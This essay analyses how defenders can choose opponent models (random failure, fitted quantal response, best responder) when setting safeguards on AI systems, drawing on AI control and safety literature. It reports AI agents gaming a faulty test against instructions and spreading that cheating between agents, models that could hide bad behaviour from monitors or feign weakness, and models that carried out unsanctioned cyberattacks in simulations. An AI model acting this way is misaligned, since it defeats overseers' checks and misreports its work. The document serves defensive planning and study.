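The result is less of a problem for a defender than for someone building a machine to serve people's wishes, because the defender mainly needs to predict attacks. The explanations all fit the behaviour already observed, but their predictions differ when something changes. An attacker that follows a fixed rule of hitting B will do so even after the guard leaves A, while one that wants damage will switch to A once coverage there falls below two thirds. A defender can test for the switch, but if it happens, a slightly longer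 rule, "A below two thirds, otherwise B", fits just as well and does not predict what the attacker would do about a third target. The reversed explanation, that the attacker is trying to prevent damage but plans badly, matters when a developer upgrades the system, because better planning would make that attacker harmless but make one that wants damage more dangerous.

### Assumptions and evidence that could help

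Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable mistake. Quantal response already makes several of these by requiring λ to be positive, keeping the payoffs fixed and making mistakes rarer the more they reduce the payoff. These assumptions are sensible for a poacher, because we know well what humans want and how they err, but they are less secure for a language model.

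Separate evidence about ability can replace some of the assumptions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses small subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then checks how fully it uses those abilities in a larger task. If a model can measure accurately but takes too few measurements when the result depends on them, lack of skill doesn't explain the failure. Goal-directedness measured this way was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance. But here too the experimenters supplied the goals, so a high score doesn't show that a model has lasting aims of its own.

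An analyst can also examine the internal activations of a learned system, which isn't possible with a human opponent such as a poacher. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a model that has to cross a grid to reach a goal square. The method decodes the model's beliefs about the grid and its planned moves from its activations, then compares its actions with those beliefs. A wrong turn that fits the model's mistaken beliefs about the grid is no reason to suspect a different goal. However, finding a plan in the activations doesn't prove that the plan causes the action, and the analyst still has to decide which internal pattern counts as a goal.

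Developers also know which behaviour they rewarded in training. This is a useful but incomplete guide to a system's preferences, since Wang and colleagues found some with no obvious origin in those rewards, such as a dislike of real estate tasks.

### Errors that spread between agents

If a system's failures are mostly scattered, running several copies and combining their answers should help. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for o4-mini on science questions. With E independent attempts, the variance fell to 1/E of its original value, while the bias stayed the same. When the errors of any two copies have a correlation r, the variance falls only to

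(1 + (E − 1)r) / E

of its original value. For 32 copies, that is about 3% if the errors are independent and 52% if r is 0.5.

Errors can become correlated because the copies see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

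As a rough illustration, two independent agents that each cheat 7% of the time would both cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing the first one's cheat accepted, both cheat in 6.6% of cases, about 13 times as often. A defender who tested each agent separately would badly underestimate the chance that both cheat.

The cheating also spread without any label of acceptance. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. No agent cheated on the networks' next problem.

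These numbers come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Using different models might therefore limit the spread of cheating, although Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models get larger.

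It isn't clear whether the agents' goals changed. They may always have wanted their work accepted and only learned from the record what the checker would accept. That would explain why they copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they saw. Perhaps the example showed them a method they hadn't thought of, or perhaps seeing a teammate break the rule weakened their own tendency to follow it. A defender who wants to stop the cheating needs to know which, because hiding rejected code would keep agents from learning the method, while stating the rule more clearly would help only if the example had weakened their tendency to follow it.

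## Choosing an opponent model for a learned system

A defender usually has to set safeguards before anyone knows what a learned system is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. In the two-target example, the guard could be a reviewer who has time to check only one of two kinds of work. An attack is any damaging failure, whether or not the system intended it. The defender can treat these failures as random, fit an intermediate model to them, fit such a model but also cap the possible loss, or plan for a best responder.

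In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) call not knowing how an opponent makes decisions "concept uncertainty", and separate it from uncertainty about the opponent's payoffs and from chance. The table shows the loss from choosing the wrong model when the fitted λ is 0.5 and the defender caps the worst-case average loss at 2.77, which is 0.1 above the minimax loss.

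| Model the defender uses | Coverage of A | Loss if failures are random | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss to a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 1 | 2 | 3.52 | 4 |
| Fitted model | 0.72 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Fitted model, capped loss | 0.69 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
| Best responder | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

### What has to be true of the system

The random model is right if the system fails at the same rate whatever the reviewer checks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describing Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use "mistakes" to mean harm that a system causes without realising it. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes because there is no adversary. If the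 reviewer changes the schedule and the failures move in response, the random model is wrong.

Retraining can concentrate failures in less guarded work even if the system has no strategy. Suppose a system fails equally often at A and B, reviewers catch 90% of the failures at A and 10% of those at B, and retraining removes exactly the failures they catch. Nine out of ten remaining failures are then at B. Relatedly, Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training on a monitor's verdicts, because the system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. A defender who retrains on caught failures should therefore expect the random model to become less accurate, whatever the system's goals.

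A fitted intermediate model suits a system that responds to safeguards imperfectly but fairly consistently. The system's payoffs must also stay fixed, and the evidence on coherence makes that doubtful for some systems. The clearest evidence against such a model is a poor prediction of how the system responds to a safeguard that the analyst left out of the fit. Other warning signs are a λ that rises when the system gets more time to reason, and failures that change more with context than with incentives.

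A cap on losses lets the defender use a fitted model without fully trusting it. The capped plan in the table gets 69% of the saving from full tuning and takes 44% of the risk. The cap still depends on knowing the worst case, which requires a complete list of targets and a reasonable estimate of each one's value. A failure at an unlisted target is evidence against this model even if it does little damage.

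Planning for a best responder makes sense if the system knows the defence, can work out the best reply and reliably acts on it. If nobody knows what the system values, it is safest to assume that it values whatever would hurt the defender most, which leads to the minimax plan. If the system keeps passing up easy and damaging opportunities, that is evidence against this model, but only weak evidence if the system could gain by feigning weakness.

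A defender can also use the minimax plan without believing that the system is a best responder. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris compares this with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a scheme that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions.

### How confident the defender has to be

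Suppose the defender has an estimate of λ and has to choose between the coverage tuned to it and the minimax coverage of 2/3. If the estimate is right, tuning saves 0.028/λ per attack. If the attacker is really a best responder, tuning costs 0.113/λ. A defender whose confidence in the estimate is p should tune only if

p × 0.028/λ > (1 − p) × 0.113/λ.

The λ cancels, so the condition is p > 0.113 / (0.028 + 0.113), or about 80%. Tuning the plan to a noisier attacker saves more, but it also moves the guard further and risks proportionally more.

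Smaller moves require less confidence. The capped plan in the table is worthwhile above 72% confidence, and a very slight increase in A's coverage is worthwhile above 67%, because an attacker who finds the two targets almost equally attractive still hits A about half the time. The gains in this range are small, however. At 75% confidence and a λ of 0.5, even the best move saves less than 0.005 per attack.

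These thresholds assume that a successful attack does the same damage whoever carries it out. A capable attacker may do more damage, for example by using a success to weaken other safeguards. If a best responder does m times as much damage at both targets, the possible loss from tuning becomes 0.113m/λ, while the gain stays the same.

| Damage by a best responder, relative to a noisy attacker | Confidence needed for full tuning | Confidence needed for any move |
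|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 67% |
| 2 times | 89% | 80% |
| 10 times | 98% | 95% |
| 100 times | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The defender also has to remain confident in the opponent model until the next refit. Suppose each upgrade to a learned system has a 10% chance of turning it from a noisy attacker into something close to a best responder. A defender who is certain that today's version is noisy should be only 81% confident that the system is still noisy after two upgrades, and 73% after three.

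The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that probability estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The defender has the same difficulty estimating p, but only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. Where a capable attacker could do a hundred times the damage, nobody is likely to have good grounds for 99.8% confidence, so the defender should keep the minimax plan.

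### The case for an intermediate model

Banks and colleagues object that game theory generally finds "pessimistic and expensive solutions", because it assumes an opponent who will do as much damage as possible. They point out that many opponents are less ruthless and less calculating. In the two-target example, assuming the worst lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.06 per attack if the attacker has a λ of 0.5.

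Planning for the worst adds much more to the defender's loss when the plan guards against attacks that the system can't carry out. For example, there might be a third target, C, worth 8. Attacking it takes a skill the system may not have. A defender who plans for the worst splits the guard's time equally between A and C, leaves B unguarded and loses 4. If the system can't attack C, the defender could use the original plan for A and B and lose only 2.67. Knowing this therefore reduces the loss by 1.33 per attack, more than twenty times the reduction from knowing that the system's λ is 0.5.

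But if the defender leaves C unguarded and the system can attack it, the loss is 8 instead of 4. Removing the guard from C therefore makes sense only if the defender is at least 75% sure that C is out of reach. Shah and colleagues would base this judgement on tests of dangerous capabilities. They call the result an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm.

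AI developers also have far more data than Boston's planners had, and current systems fail often enough to show patterns, as they did in Vaid's experiments. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An analyst can fit a model to such records and test its forecasts, although the records cover only the kinds of failure that testers know how to provoke.

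Hägele and colleagues expect many failures to resemble accidents, and they recommend more work on "preventing unpredictable accidents rather than solely defending against coherent malicious behavior". Their case is weaker where developers have rewarded the wrong thing. They didn't think this was a significant problem in their own tasks, but they worry that where it is significant, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

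Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view by considering how organisations adopt technology. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A deceptive system might pass those early tests, but they consider deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can examine a system's internals, and that advances in AI help to detect deception as well as to carry it out.

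### The case against

Shlegeris takes the opposite view when a system is trying to get past its safeguards: "we're being optimized against and so we have to use worst-case thinking". If ten people check such a system's proposed actions for hidden tricks, it will probably find one they miss. Blocking most of the tricks achieves little, because the system will use one of those that remain. Shlegeris largely agrees here with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended this attitude in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about building secure software.

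Shlegeris doesn't extend this reasoning to the training process that produces the system. Training is not an adversary, so the risk at that stage depends on how common dangerous systems are among those it might produce. This makes training closer to a game against nature, even if the resulting system is a best responder. A defender can reasonably use probabilities to judge whether a developer has produced a dangerous system, and then plan for the worst when deciding what to let a suspect system do.

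An intermediate model also depends on the opponent's competence staying about the same as when the analyst fitted the model. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

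AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what the public could do with these models. They also measure how well the models perform an assigned task, not what they would choose to do. But an inability argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong about the next model in the series. In the three-target example, a defender who had removed the guard from C because of that argument would now lose 8 instead of 4.

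The improvement looks less sudden on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any of the most difficult challenges.

Part of the difference probably comes from all-or-nothing scoring. An earlier AISI network required 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If a system gets each of 32 independent steps right 90% of the time, it completes the whole series only 3% of the time, compared with 72% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A gradual gain in reliability can therefore look like a jump in capability, and it does sharply increase the risk to a defender who suffers damage only when the whole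 attack succeeds.

Developers have the least evidence about the worst failures. Shah and colleagues argue that developers have to prepare for severe harms before seeing them, because waiting for an example would mean allowing the harm they are trying to prevent. A clean test record is weak evidence that such failures won't happen. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system isn't behaving well only because it recognises them.

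Many copies of one system may all fail in the same way, which creates further problems. If the copies' choices have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred attacks give about as much information on the average attack rate as two independent attacks. An analyst who counted them as a hundred independent attacks would be far too confident in the fitted λ. The copies can also do a great deal of damage before anyone refits the model. If 1,000 copies become best responders overnight and each attacks once, the defender loses four times as much from having tuned the coverage for noisy attackers as the tuning would have saved against 1,000 noisy attacks.

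Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that AISI found the jump by testing, and that it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before public release. That supports their confidence in testing, provided that testers examine every new version and the system doesn't hide its ability. It doesn't support relying on an earlier version's record. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes the idea that society can label some risks speculative and give them low priority, or put off preparing until a risk is more immediate.

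Shah and colleagues take a position between these. They plan for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. They rely on "approximate continuity", meaning that a fairly gradual increase in computing power and research effort won't produce a large jump in general ability. They don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. A defender can likewise plan for a system somewhat stronger than the one just tested, as long as the defender reviews the plan before each large increase in scale.

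### A procedure

One system may need several opponent models, because it can work behind several safeguards with different stakes. The defender can start by sorting the safeguards by how much damage could occur before someone fixes the problem. Paul Christiano uses a similar test in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, because no small number of decisions can do much harm before developers retrain it.

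Christiano measures this by ρ × k, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on new data. Suppose a coding assistant makes 200 decisions a day, each can waste at most $50, and developers need three days to correct it. It can waste at most $30,000 in that time. If one decision could instead erase a company's only backup, quick retraining would not help.

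Christiano warns that small decisions can add up to a disaster if people can't understand what the system is doing. A safeguard therefore belongs in the low-stakes group only if reviewers would recognise a failure when they saw one. *Low stakes alignment* gives no cutoff in dollars, so a defender will have to choose one.

The defender should then ask how often reviewers actually see failures of each kind. Together, the two answers suggest a starting model.

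| | Reviewers often see failures | Reviewers rarely or never see failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Fitted model, or random failure if the failures don't follow the safeguards | Random failure, with ordinary testing |
| **High stakes** | Fitted model with capped losses | Best responder |

A coding assistant that sometimes skips tests belongs at the top left. Permission to change the system's own monitoring belongs at the bottom right, because one failure there could hide all later ones. *AI safety mindset*, an Alignment Forum article, urges developers to fix flaws that seem merely theoretical, but it accepts that the maker of a simple word processor might wait for a customer to complain. It reserves the stricter practice for systems such as the software for a space probe or a nuclear reactor, where developers cannot wait for a failure before fixing a flaw.

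The defender should also decide in advance what will trigger a refit. The most obvious trigger is a new version, but new tools, more time to reason or a large increase in the number of copies should also count. The defender should then return to the minimax plan until the analyst has a new estimate. In the two-target example, attacks under that plan contain no information about λ, so the new estimate has to come from separate tests or a decoy.

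Uncertain test results should also be a trigger. In 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. OpenAI scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level.

The share of attacks on each target can provide another trigger. In the two-target example, A should receive about 42% of attacks under the tuned plan. If A's true share falls below one third, which happens once λ is about twice the estimate, the tuned plan does worse than the minimax plan. It takes roughly 140 independent attacks to tell these two shares apart reliably, so this trigger is useful only where failures are common.

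The defender should also give every fitted model an early expiry date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Someone who had planned for one doubling in eight months would have faced more than a threefold increase at the faster rate. A review schedule based on an old trend can go out of date in the same way, although task length isn't the same as λ.

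Signs of a bad choice can appear before a serious loss. If the analyst needs a new λ for every situation, the fitted model describes old failures but doesn't predict new ones. If reviewers catch fewer failures but customers report as many as before, the failures have probably moved to work that nobody checks, and the random model is wrong. A worst-case plan is too cautious if reviewers spend most of their time on attacks that the current version can't carry out, while common failures get through. A cap on losses has stopped working if the defender raises it after every quiet month.
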